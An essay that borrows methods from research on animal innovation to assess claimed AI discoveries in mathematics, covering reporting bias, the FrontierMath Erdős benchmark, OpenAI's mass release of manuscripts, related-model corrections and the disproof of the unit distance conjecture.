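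Observers who set out to record new behaviour know how long they watched, and they can record dull cases as well as striking ones. Orangutan researchers have used this method to compare wild groups with one another and with captive animals. But covering a few hundred animals of one species takes years, so this method can't replace the journal counts for comparing hundreds of species.

### A field count for mathematics

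Most of this procedure transfers to AI. An evaluator can fix a list of sources and a period, read everything in them, and have two people judge independently whether each result is new. A known method applied to a new problem is the nearest equivalent of a food-type innovation, and a new method that of a technical one. Research effort can be measured by the number of problems attempted and the money spent on them. Companies can measure these far more exactly than anyone can measure how much birdwatching people do.

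Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems is the closest equivalent to the ornithologists' short notes. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom started it in 2023 as a private list and added a comments section in August 2025. In the 20 months before that, 111 problems had changed from "open" to "solved", some because people had found or confirmed old proofs. The comments attracted a community of professionals and amateurs just as language models were becoming useful for mathematics. Any later rise in solutions therefore reflects both better models and many more people trying, much as a new bird reserve with a visitor centre would lead to more sightings.

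Members of this community also compiled a wiki page of AI contributions to the problems, hosted on GitHub with other material about the site that the mathematician Terence Tao maintains. It has separate categories for solutions that AI found alone, solutions it found with people, literature searches, and translations of proofs into computer-checkable form. It also distinguishes full solutions from partial and incorrect ones, and records results that turned out to have precedents. The page includes warnings that the problems vary enormously in difficulty and that people seldom report failures.

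The community is good at catching mistakes, and AI solutions can get quicker scrutiny than most bird notes do. On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto posted an AI solution to problem 333 that he and Liam Price believed was the first of its kind. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper.

The count still lacks a measure of research effort. Barreto and Price gave GPT-5.2 batches of problems and found that it made little progress if they told it a problem was unsolved, so they made problems sound easier than they were. Price also passed each answer to a fresh copy of the model for checking, and repeated this until the solution looked workable. In January 2026 they solved problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier proof. This was a real success, but estimating how often such a method works would require knowing how many problems were in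 the batches and how many rounds each one took.

### Why announced successes are weak evidence

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the written version of a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, Tao (2026) observes that a claim that AI can do research mathematics doesn't specify which tools can do it, on which problems, at what cost, with how much supervision and how often. An announcement of a solved problem usually specifies the problem and little else.

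Tao complains that companies and researchers announce successes and not failures. He says they also often leave out how many attempts they made, how much computing they used, how much people helped, and how far earlier literature had dealt with the problem. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, sort these complaints into four shortcomings (reporting bias, costs, human guidance and contamination) and add a fifth, that nobody systematically tries different models on the same problems.

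Reporting bias distorts a count of innovations more than any other problem. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Ten solutions would be a 50% success rate if the model had tried 20 such problems and a 0.5% rate if it had tried 2,000. Either rate would be remarkable, but they would lead to very different expectations about whether the model would solve the next problem.

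Contamination is harder to correct for because it is a matter of degree, which a simple count of solved problems doesn't record. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a solution already in the literature. Towards the other, it applies or recombines known results in ways that can amount to proper research. They add that it can be hard to tell where a solution lies, since even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to an existing method that everyone had missed.

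Another problem, which doesn't arise with birds, is that the owners of AI systems care how many discoveries are counted. Tao argues that financial incentives in the AI industry reward achievements that are easy to quote and compare, and cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. A company can raise its total by choosing neglected problems that happen to suit its model. This wouldn't be dishonest, but it would make the total a worse guide to what the model can do on other problems.

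The number of confirmed discoveries also depends partly on how much time mathematicians have to check proofs. Tao reports that sites such as Bloom's already hold dozens of AI-generated proofs, and that no expert has volunteered to vouch for many of them.

### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, is an attempt to correct the count by choosing the problems in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems on his site that were still open in August 2026. He looked for the most interesting and apparently difficult ones, and included a conjecture only if a person's solution to it would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

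Each model gets one attempt per problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It works without internet access or human help, but has mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022. A separate program then checks that the model has proved exactly the right statement without adding assumptions. This deals with all the shortcomings except contamination, which Adamczewski and Bloom address by using open problems.

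In the first evaluation, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%. Two other OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) scored 0%. Weeks earlier, the mathematician Levent Alpöge had announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, and said that it came from Claude Fable 5. Someone who knew only about the announcement would probably overestimate how often the model solves such problems. Its 0% score doesn't show that it never solves them, because solving none of 68 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

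Two successes against none is also weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra is the better solver. If each success had been equally likely to go to GPT-6 Astra or to one particular rival, it would have got both a quarter of the time. Repeated attempts provide stronger evidence. Epoch AI ran GPT-6 Astra on the problems again with varying setups. Including the benchmark run, it solved one problem in all six attempts and the other in all four, always for less than $300. The other four models had failed at both.

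Across all these attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once. Counting every success would give 14, so the rule about first instances matters here too. However, after a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the six solutions to problem 74 contained three distinct arguments, as did the four solutions to problem 126. By that standard, the model produced nine distinct arguments for the five problems. Ornithologists can almost never test the same bird again from the same starting point to see whether it invents something else.

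Further attempts solved more problems, but at a higher cost per problem. The benchmark run solved two problems for roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 each. All the attempts together solved five and cost more than $220,000, so the three extra problems cost about $67,000 each, although part of that money went on solving the first two again. Bird research has similar diminishing returns, so dividing a species' innovation count by research effort underrates well-studied species.

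The fixed budget also excluded what may be the most historic result. Problem 1, which dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that, for a set of *n* numbers, the largest member could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. GPT-6 Astra proved that it can fall below any such fraction. It did so during the benchmark run, because the software was charging it at another model's lower prices and let the attempt go over budget. The attempt actually cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it in the score. They were right to keep to the rule, but the 3% therefore leaves out a solution to what was probably the oldest open Erdős problem.

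Requiring proofs in Lean may also make the score understate how much mathematics a model can do. A model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in a form that Lean can verify, especially if the argument uses results missing from Lean's library. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026 with an 18-page proof, but a later version in Lean ran to 1.2 million lines.

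Three of the 68 conjectures also address the same problem, which is how many colours are needed to paint a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has one conjecture for each. A proof of any one would disprove the other two, so a single discovery could add more than four percentage points to a model's score, which is more than GPT-6 Astra's total.

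By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That total covers every solver and every budget, so it is not any single model's score, but it does show how quickly the set is losing its novelty. None of the models Epoch AI had tested by then had training data recent enough to include the solutions, but future models will.

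Epoch AI suggests removing problems solved before a new model's training cutoff and comparing all models on the rest. This protects against contamination but is unfair to GPT-6 Astra, because the removed problems would include the ones it solved. On the 51 problems still unsolved at the end of October, its original run would score zero however good it was. Retesting GPT-6 Astra would only partly help, since the problems it finds easiest would still be missing.

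### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the largest release of AI mathematics so far. Its 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, contain solutions or progress on 372 problems. Unlike the August announcement, this one came with the number of problems the model was given, which was about 4,000 according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

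If progress counts as success, the model succeeded on 372 of 4,000 problems, or about 9.3%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63% of those 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Counting only the full solutions, about 234, gives a success rate of 5.9%. Dividing the number of manuscripts by the number of problems would give 18%, which is meaningless because many problems have more than one manuscript.

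The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a single sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Three of 722 is a very low rate, and Leech and colleagues consider the repairs that 14 other papers needed to be normal for research mathematics. But the episode shows that one error can invalidate several results in a batch, so an evaluator should record which results depend on which.

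The release addresses Tao's complaints fairly well. It gives the approximate number of problems attempted, and 42% of the results come with complete Lean proofs. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost per problem with a result, including failures, was about 11 times higher, roughly $1,100 to $11,000. There is less information about human guidance because OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. An evaluator would also want a list of the failures, which would show what kinds of problem the model can't yet solve.

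The achievement is enormous. According to Leech and colleagues, the solved problems include 90 from a list of 500 that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics, and at least three of the solutions are of the standard that wins a Fields Medal, the subject's highest honour. They also classify 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, as counterexamples. These are not equivalent to the food-type group, because a counterexample can require a new method and a general proof can be routine. Specialists will need much longer to sort the results by how new their methods are.

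### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

Researchers have now disclosed the number of problems attempted in several projects. The table includes Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which attempted 700 Erdős problems, and a later DeepMind system that searches for proofs in Lean. The table's figure for Aletheia is Quanta Magazine's count of four solved problems. Feng and colleagues counted five apparently new results, including partial solutions.

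| System | Attempted | What counts as a success | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, December 2025 | 700 open Erdős problems | Apparently new solution | 4 | 0.6% |
| DeepMind's Lean system, May 2026 | 353 formal statements | Checked proof or disproof | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | 68 selected conjectures | Checked proof or disproof for $300 or less | 2 | 2.9% |
| OpenAI's unreleased model, October 2026 | About 4,000 open problems | Complete solution | About 234 | 5.9% |

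The models certainly improved over the ten months, but the rates in the last column can't be used to measure by how much, or to rank the models. Bloom has long criticised the use of his whole site as a benchmark, because many of the problems that AI solved were obscure and needed only a straightforward change to a well-known technique. Others, including the unit distance conjecture, had been the subject of numerous papers. GPT-6 Astra was tested only on problems that Bloom had picked for their difficulty and that earlier AI systems had failed to solve in months of attempts.

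Differences in the mix of easy and hard problems can reverse a comparison between two systems. Suppose system A solves 30% of easy problems and 2% of hard ones, while system B solves 40% and 4%. B is better at both. But if 90% of A's test problems are easy and only 10% of B's are, A will score 27.2% overall and B 7.6%. Correcting for effort would not help, because the two systems might have put the same effort into each problem.

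The rows also count different things. Quanta Magazine, quoting DeepMind, describes the Lean system as solving 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that the 353 were formal statements, some of which were parts or variants of the same problem. The nine successes covered seven problems, of which only four were unambiguously resolved. The success rate was much higher in the second round of First Proof, where seven of ten questions received a passing answer from at least one of four AI systems, but those questions all had short proofs that their authors already knew.

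To rank AI systems, an evaluator has to give them the same problems, budget, and rule for success. If that is impossible, the evaluator can compare two systems on only the problems both attempted. There may be few of these, and they are impossible to find if a company publishes only its successes.

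## Checking that laboratory tests predict innovation in the field

Field innovation counts take years to build, whereas novel-task tests take days, so the tests would be a convenient substitute. But they can replace the counts only if the species that do well on them are also the ones that innovate in the wild. Audet and colleagues checked this with 203 birds of 15 species, most of them caught in the wild around a field station in New York State.

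### Seven tests for each bird

Four of the tests were small puzzle boxes that required different movements. Each bird had to pull a cork lid from a flask, flip a plastic lid off a container, tear through aluminium foil, or drag a container out of an enclosure by a stick. It had up to ten five-minute trials with each box, and a bird that never succeeded scored 11. Tearing foil, which is close to what tits did to milk bottles, was the easiest task (139 birds solved it), and dragging the stick was the hardest (80 did). Solvers then had to succeed a second time, which helps rule out flukes. All 139 foil solvers and 71 of the 80 stick solvers did so.

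The other three tests measured abilities that researchers often group with innovation under the label "behavioural flexibility". In the colour test, the bird learned whether food was in the yellow or the green container. The next day, the researchers tested reversal learning by switching which colour held the food. In the self-control test, food lay inside a transparent cylinder, and the bird had to go round to an open end without first pecking at the wall. All three seem relevant because an innovator presumably has to stop doing what doesn't work and remember what does.

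The colour test used the containers from the lid-flipping task, so the researchers first taught every bird that had failed that task to flip the lid. Otherwise, a bird that struggled with the lids would have seemed bad at learning colours.

### Why fifteen species are not fifteen independent data points

Each species has a single innovation rate, shared by all its birds. Testing more blue jays therefore gives a better estimate of how well blue jays open boxes, but no more evidence about whether innovative species open them better.

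Species are not fully independent data points when testing whether laboratory problem solving predicts innovation in the field. Suppose five species in one family solve problems well and innovate often, while five in another family do neither. These ten species may provide little more than two independent data points, because each family may have inherited both traits from a single ancestor in which they coincided by chance.

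Audet and colleagues therefore used a phylogenetic mixed model. It predicts each bird's number of trials from its species' innovation rate, and it allows closely related species to score similarly simply because they share ancestry. The more evolutionary history two species share, the more similarity the model attributes to it. It also allows for other differences between species and capture sites. The researchers checked whether shyness, fear of new objects, fasting time, body condition, type of reward, breadth of diet or captive breeding could explain the results.

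### The test that predicted innovation

The table gives the model's estimates, with 95% intervals in brackets. Fewer trials mean better performance, so a negative estimate means that more innovative species did better.

| Test | Technical innovation | Food innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle boxes | −0.204 (−0.362 to −0.047) | −0.046 (−0.224 to 0.132) |
| Colour learning | −0.014 (−0.107 to 0.080) | 0.034 (−0.051 to 0.118) |
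| Reversal learning | −0.050 (−0.180 to 0.079) | 0.003 (−0.120 to 0.125) |
| Self-control | 0.034 (−0.108 to 0.177) | 0.059 (−0.071 to 0.188) |

Only the first interval excludes zero. Trials and innovations are both on logarithmic scales, so at face value a species with twice as many technical innovations as an equally well-studied one needs about 13% fewer trials (2^−0.204 is 0.87), with an interval of about 3% to 22%.

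Some of the null results are stronger than others. For the three flexibility tests, the intervals for technical innovation exclude an effect as large as −0.204, though this comparison is rough because the tests had different trial limits. The interval for puzzle boxes and food innovation includes an effect that large. The study is therefore good evidence that the boxes predict technical innovation, but weak evidence that they predict it better than they predict food innovation.

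A test can therefore seem relevant to innovation but fail to predict it. Persistence may be part of the reason, since it helps a bird open a box but also keeps it returning to the old colour after a reversal. Shyer birds were also worse at the boxes but better at reversal and self-control. A plausible argument that a test measures innovation is a reason to try it, but establishing construct validity requires comparing its scores with something outside the test. Even the positive result rests on 15 species from one laboratory, and I would want to see it repeated elsewhere before relying on the size of the effect.

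### Whether individuals differ consistently

The link holds between species, but the best solver among a dozen blue jays isn't necessarily the one most likely to invent something in the wild. Among the 203 birds, individual scores on different kinds of test showed no coherent pattern, except that birds quick to learn a colour also tended to be quick to learn the reversal.

Biologists measure consistency with repeatability (R), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between individuals. R varies widely between studies. *Neophobia and innovation in Critically Endangered Bali myna, Leucopsar rothschildi* reported an R of 0.60 for the time birds took to solve three tasks. *Effects of sibling competition and physiological and behavioural differences on problem-solving* reported an R of 0.19 across two tasks in wild cavies, which was not statistically significant.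 *Characterizing innovators* found no repeatability in birds between a lever-pulling task and a paper-ripping task.

Repeatability (R) also depends on the time between trials. In *Innovative problem-solving in wild hyenas is reliable across time and contexts*, Johnson-Ulrich, Holekamp and Hambrick (2020) gave wild spotted hyenas a box with four different doors. Among the 23 hyenas that opened it at least once, R was 0.40 across the doors. It was 0.93 for trials less than a day apart, but only 0.10, and not statistically significant, for trials at least 17 days apart. Testing an animal in a single session can therefore make its performance look much more stable than it is.

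Averaging scores over several tasks makes the measure more reliable. If R is 0.40 for one task, the average of four tasks has a reliability of about 4 × 0.40 / (1 + 3 × 0.40), or 0.73. If R is 0.19, the average of four tasks has a reliability of only 0.48, and reaching 0.80 would take about 17 tasks.

Learning may also matter more to differences within a species than to differences between species. Cauchard, Bize and Doligez (2024), in *How to solve novel problems*, fitted doors to the nest boxes of wild great tits in Sweden, so that parents had to pull a string to reach their chicks. The birds succeeded in 384 of 884 tests (43%). After the door first moved, eventual solvers directed 51% of their touches at the door or string, up from 36%, while birds that never solved the task stayed at about 32%. Cauchard and colleagues conclude that the solvers had learned to associate the string with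 the moving door.

This doesn't contradict the null result for colour learning, because that study compared species, while the great tit study compared individuals of one species. The great tit study also measured learning during the task itself, which may exaggerate the importance of learning, because a solver's record ends with a successful pull and so always includes at least one correct touch. Cauchard and colleagues also accept that the solvers may simply have paid more attention to the door.

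### Whether novelty tests predict AI discoveries

Nobody seems to have published an equivalent of the 15-species study for AI models. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell says that models excel on many benchmarks but that their scores rarely predict what they can do in the real world. *TCS-BENCH* (2026) describes the opposite gap, in which AI agents achieve things in research that standard benchmarks cannot measure. Both claims may be true of different benchmarks.

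*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, by Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), is the closest existing work. They wrote 1,125 questions about 43 kinds of research task, then had models work on eight related projects by proposing ideas, getting results from simulations or other computer checks, and trying again. Scores on the questions only partly predicted success on the projects. GPT-5 scored 85% on questions about planning the synthesis of a molecule, but in the related synthesis project the leading models did no better than traditional specialised software, and the much older GPT-4o beat GPT-5.

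The opposite happened with metal compounds. No model was good at answering questions about their properties, but three models found the compound that best met the project's target among 1.37 million candidates within 100 proposals. A random choice of 100 would include it about once in 13,700 attempts. These models are now old, and choosing from a fixed list is a limited kind of innovation. Still, the two mismatches are a reason not to use questions about research in place of tests of doing research.

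Model rankings also differ between research tasks. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues, 2026) tested eight frontier models on twelve problems in high-energy physics, astrophysics and neuroscience. One model did best on five of the twelve problems but did not have the best average in any of the three fields.

A novelty test is useful only if it predicts discoveries better than model size and ordinary exams already do. A simple correlation between test scores and discoveries would not show this, because newer models tend to do better at almost everything. For example, GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on both ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Erdős, but it is also a newer model from the same company. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) shows that standard statistical methods for extracting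 a general ability from many benchmark scores often produce a stand-in for model size.

### The study that AI research needs

Researchers have already built most of what this check needs. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, with a budget of $50 each. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30% of them, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. On a random 100 of the conjectures, with $200 each, scores ranged from 29% to 44%. These scores distinguish models much better than those on FrontierMath Erdős, where most models solved nothing. However, most of the conjectures have probably had little attention, so settling them is weaker evidence that a model can make important discoveries.

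In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers rather than hand-picking problems. GPT models proposed solutions to 125 of them, and 84% of those passed a check by another copy of the model. However, the checking models classed roughly 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two rounds as ones a specialist would routinely try. A count of solutions therefore needs to be reported with a rating of their novelty.

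The test setup can also change the ranking. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, gave seven AI agents 40 recently solved mathematics problems without access to the solutions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved none and tied for last when the agents could stop at any time, but solved four and came second when the software kept prompting them to use their full three hours.

A study that joined these pieces would need to:

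1. Choose many models that differ in developer, size and age.
2. Give them all several novel-task tests of different kinds, along with ordinary exams for comparison.
3. Give them all the same random sample of open problems, with the same budget and setup, and record every attempt.
4. Have specialists rate the novelty of each solution without knowing which model produced it.
5. Check whether adding the novelty scores improves predictions for models that played no part in fitting the statistics.

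To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, the study would need about 29 independent models, or about 85 for a correlation of 0.3. Although plenty of models are available, finding that many independent ones is not easy.

### Correcting for related models

Developers often build a new model from an existing one, or train it on the same data or on another model's answers. Treating each version as independent evidence is like treating every species in one innovative bird family that way. Suppose a study has 30 models in six families of five, and family membership accounts for 80% of the variation in both the novelty scores and the discovery scores. For detecting a correlation, those models provide only about as much evidence as 30 / (1 + 4 × 0.8 × 0.8), or eight, independent ones.

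Models from different companies can still perform alike, so sorting models by company is not enough. Song and colleagues found that the scores of leading models from four companies rose and fell together across research tasks, with correlations above 0.8 in chemistry and physics. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) studied 38 models and found that pairs whose answers had more similar structure tended to choose the same wrong answers, even after allowing for meaning and ability.

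*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) uses tools from genetics to measure how closely language models are related. It treats a fragment of text as a gene and each way of continuing it as a variant of that gene. Every model continues the same 128 fragments 32 times each. The similarity of two models is Σ*P*₁*P*₂ / √(Σ*P*₁² × Σ*P*₂²), where *P*₁ and *P*₂ are how often each model gives a continuation, and each sum is over all continuations. If one model continues a fragment with "mat" 80% of the time and "sofa" 20%, and another does so 60% and 40% of the time, their similarity on that fragment is 0.94. If they never give the same continuation, it is 0.

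Yax and colleagues built family trees of 111 open models and 45 closed ones, and the trees largely matched the known families. The similarities between models also predicted benchmark scores. When the researchers fitted their predictions to all families but one and tested them on the family left out, predicted and actual scores had an average correlation of 0.68. Related models should therefore not count as independent data points.

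An evaluator could put these similarities into a mixed model in place of the birds' evolutionary tree. Using the similarities directly is probably better than building a tree from them, because tree-building programs place every AI model at the tip of a branch, even when one is the parent of another, and are less suited to models with several sources. The measurements are less reliable for models available only through a chat interface, which adds hidden text to each fragment. For those models, an evaluator could instead use a separate baseline for each family, as *Computational Typology* (2025) does for related languages.

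The correction could also be too strong. Two unrelated models may continue a mathematical text in the same way because both are good at mathematics, and treating that similarity as kinship would remove some of the ability the study is meant to measure. Running the analysis with fragments from several subjects, with and without the correction, would show how much the conclusion depends on the correction.

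Unlike biologists, AI evaluators can still test many of their subjects' ancestors. They can give a parent model and its descendants the same novelty tests and open problems, then check whether the descendants that improved most on the tests also improved most on the problems. A correlation across unrelated models can't show whether the two improve together. Practice on ARC-style puzzles, for example, might raise a model's novelty score without changing its ability to solve open problems.

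## Judging a reported AI discovery step by step

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős made in 1946. This result is good for trying out the checks described so far because nine mathematicians had early access to the proof and published their opinions, including their disagreements.

### The conjecture

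Nine dots on a sheet of paper form eight pairs exactly an inch apart when arranged in a straight line and 12 when arranged in a three-by-three grid, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Erdős asked how fast the highest possible number of such pairs grows with the number of dots, *n*.

A grid can have more pairs of dots exactly an inch apart if its dots are closer together. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* gives the example of dots a fifth of an inch apart. Each dot well inside the grid is then an inch from 12 others, because moving five dots along covers the same distance as moving three along and four up. A spacing of 1/√65 inch gives 16 such neighbours, since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². But those neighbours are more grid steps away, so more of them fall outside the grid. On a 16-by-16 grid,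 the first spacing gives 976 pairs and the second gives 912.

Erdős showed that well-chosen spacing gives about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs, where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of dots. He conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the maximum is less than *n*^(1 + ε) once *n* is large enough. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is a constant times *n*^(4/3), which is far higher.

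The model proved that Erdős's conjecture is false. For some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement of *n* points has at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, soon showed in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) that δ can be 0.014. Most specialists had believed the conjecture. In 80 years nobody had found an arrangement with substantially more pairs than the grid, and Noga Alon, Matija Bucić and Lisa Sauermann had proved the same statement for almost every other way of measuring distance in the plane.

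### How the construction works

Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, the numbers *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Here 5 is not prime, because it equals (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Dividing the first factor by the second gives 3/5 + 4*i*/5, which is one unit from zero and corresponds to the move of three dots along and four up. Other primes that factor this way, such as 13, give more moves of length one, but each requires a finer grid, so Erdős gained very little.

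The model replaced the Gaussian integers with numbers from larger systems called number fields, in which one ordinary prime can split into many factors. These numbers form a grid in many dimensions. The construction takes the part of the grid inside a fixed window and flattens it onto the plane so that the chosen moves stay exactly one unit long.

The number of points and the number of neighbours per point both grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. In an invented example, a system of size *f* gives at most 1,000^*f* points, each with an average of at least 2^*f* neighbours one unit away. Since 2 is about 1,000^0.1, each of the *n* points has at least about *n*^0.1 neighbours on average, and the number of pairs one unit apart grows at least like *n*^1.1. The real gain is much smaller. A simplified proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and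 colleagues, 2026) gives an exponent of 1 plus about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ from one convenient choice of numbers, which is still enough to disprove the conjecture.

The argument needs an infinite sequence of ever larger number fields in which the chosen primes keep splitting and the grid doesn't become too sparse. A 1964 theorem by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich provides these fields.

### In what sense it is new

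The disproof is new to the world and is a new solution to an old problem. It also doesn't look like a fluke. After checking the proof, OpenAI ran its models on the problem again with different amounts of thinking time. In the OpenAI Podcast's *How a reasoning model cracked an 80-year-old math problem*, the researchers put the success rate at almost 50% with the longest thinking time. They also say that both of the internal models they were testing produced correct solutions.

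The proof is correct. Nine mathematicians wrote one version of it, and *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents a 14,831-line Lean version that assumes two results from earlier literature. A much longer Lean version also proves the deep background theorem.

The importance of the problem is also unusually well documented, because Thomas Bloom had put it on a list of the top ten Erdős problems on 16 April, about a month before the announcement. The proof was long for AI mathematics at the time. Castelvecchi (2026) wrote in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, published the day after the announcement, that current models could manage three or four pages at most. This proof ran to 18 pages, although mathematicians later condensed the argument to a few.

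### Precedents and borrowed parts

Nobody has found an earlier disproof, and the problem is so well known that one is very unlikely to exist.

The parts, however, came from earlier work that nobody had successfully applied to distances in the plane. Alon and colleagues trace the method for producing many numbers of size one to an argument that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh published in 2007 for another purpose. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had already built series of number fields with stronger splitting properties than the model needed. Other mathematicians had used such series to construct error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in many dimensions.

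At least one person had come close. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto briefly looked for a counterexample using number fields of limited size. He thought of letting the size grow, but found this "very scary" because such arguments take a long time and often fail. Sawin explains that the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to fix one number field and take more and more of its points. Every field then gives essentially the same result as the Gaussian integers, so nothing suggests that changing the field would help. The gain appears only if the window stays fixed and the field grows.

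The disproof is therefore mainly a recombination, with one step that was hard to find. It is difficult to be more exact because the model's paper doesn't properly cite the closely related work. Melanie Matchett Wood, a mathematician at Harvard, points out that readers would assume a person who left out such references didn't know the work. That assumption fails for a model trained on the literature. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks the model's written reasoning probably shows that it used the papers by Hajir and his co-authors.

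The model could also browse the web, so it may have looked up some of the parts during the session. The researchers mention only that it began by checking the word "unit" in the Cambridge dictionary. A full list of the pages it opened would show which parts it looked up and which it recalled.

### How many hints an expert would have needed

Gowers suggests a measure of a proof's difficulty that also helps with judging recombination. It is based on the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct the proof. If the hints take *k* bits to write down and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is roughly 2^*k* + *t*, because someone without the hints could try all 2^*k* possibilities. Ten bits of hints replace a search through about a thousand possibilities, and 40 bits replace one through about a trillion.

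For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. This could take only one bit, but Gowers would count it as more because it contradicts what almost everyone believed. He had thought a little about the problem and never considered trying to disprove it. Another hint would point towards generalising Erdős's grid. Sawin suggested a further hint, to try number fields of increasing size while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guesses that the total length of the hints is fairly short, and much shorter than for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about a related problem, the number of different distances between points. He calls this wild speculation, and nobody has yet measured the total for either proof.

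The one relevant experiment was very informal. Understanding AI reports that Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, got the publicly available GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture by giving it a small hint. This fits Gowers's guess, but someone who writes a hint after reading the solution knows which of the many possible hints to give.

### Search, attempts and guidance

OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose, with no special training in mathematics and no software for searching through proof strategies. Alon and colleagues say that it produced the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the presentation with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. This means nobody steered the argument between the question and the proof. The number of other runs is undisclosed, but it probably matters little, because one or two would often have been enough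 if the original runs had as much thinking time as the best later ones. The computing cost is also undisclosed.

The wording of the question matters more than usual here because "find a counterexample" would have given the model Gowers's first hint. According to Scientific American, the team asked neutrally whether Erdős was right. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the prompt.

Outsiders have seen only an edited version of the model's reasoning. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, notes that most of it tries to construct a counterexample. He suggests that this reflects a mixture of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a predisposition towards constructions. A predisposition deserves less credit than good intuition. If the model looks for counterexamples whatever the problem, it used a routine that happened to suit this task, as Betty the crow's wire bending may have been. An evaluator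 could test this by giving the same model equally well-supported conjectures that are true but whose proofs are unpublished. If it spends most of its time looking for counterexamples to those too, its approach to Erdős's conjecture probably didn't come from an intuition that the conjecture was false.

### The other problems

OpenAI says it tested the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", which the researchers call a selected subset. Neither source gives the number of problems, how the team chose them or what happened with the rest. Google DeepMind, by contrast, disclosed how many Erdős problems its systems attempted in each of its two projects that year.

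Without the missing number, nobody can work out the model's success rate, though the number doesn't affect whether the disproof is new. Wood raises a related concern, that the announcement leaves out all the supposed proofs by AI that turned out to be wrong. If the model also produced 50 convincing but false proofs, mathematicians would have needed a great deal of work to find the true one.

### What mathematicians made of it

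The nine agree that the result is impressive. Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's leading journal, "without any hesitation". Alon calls it an outstanding achievement, and Adamczewski and Bloom later counted it among a few AI solutions that marked a turning point.

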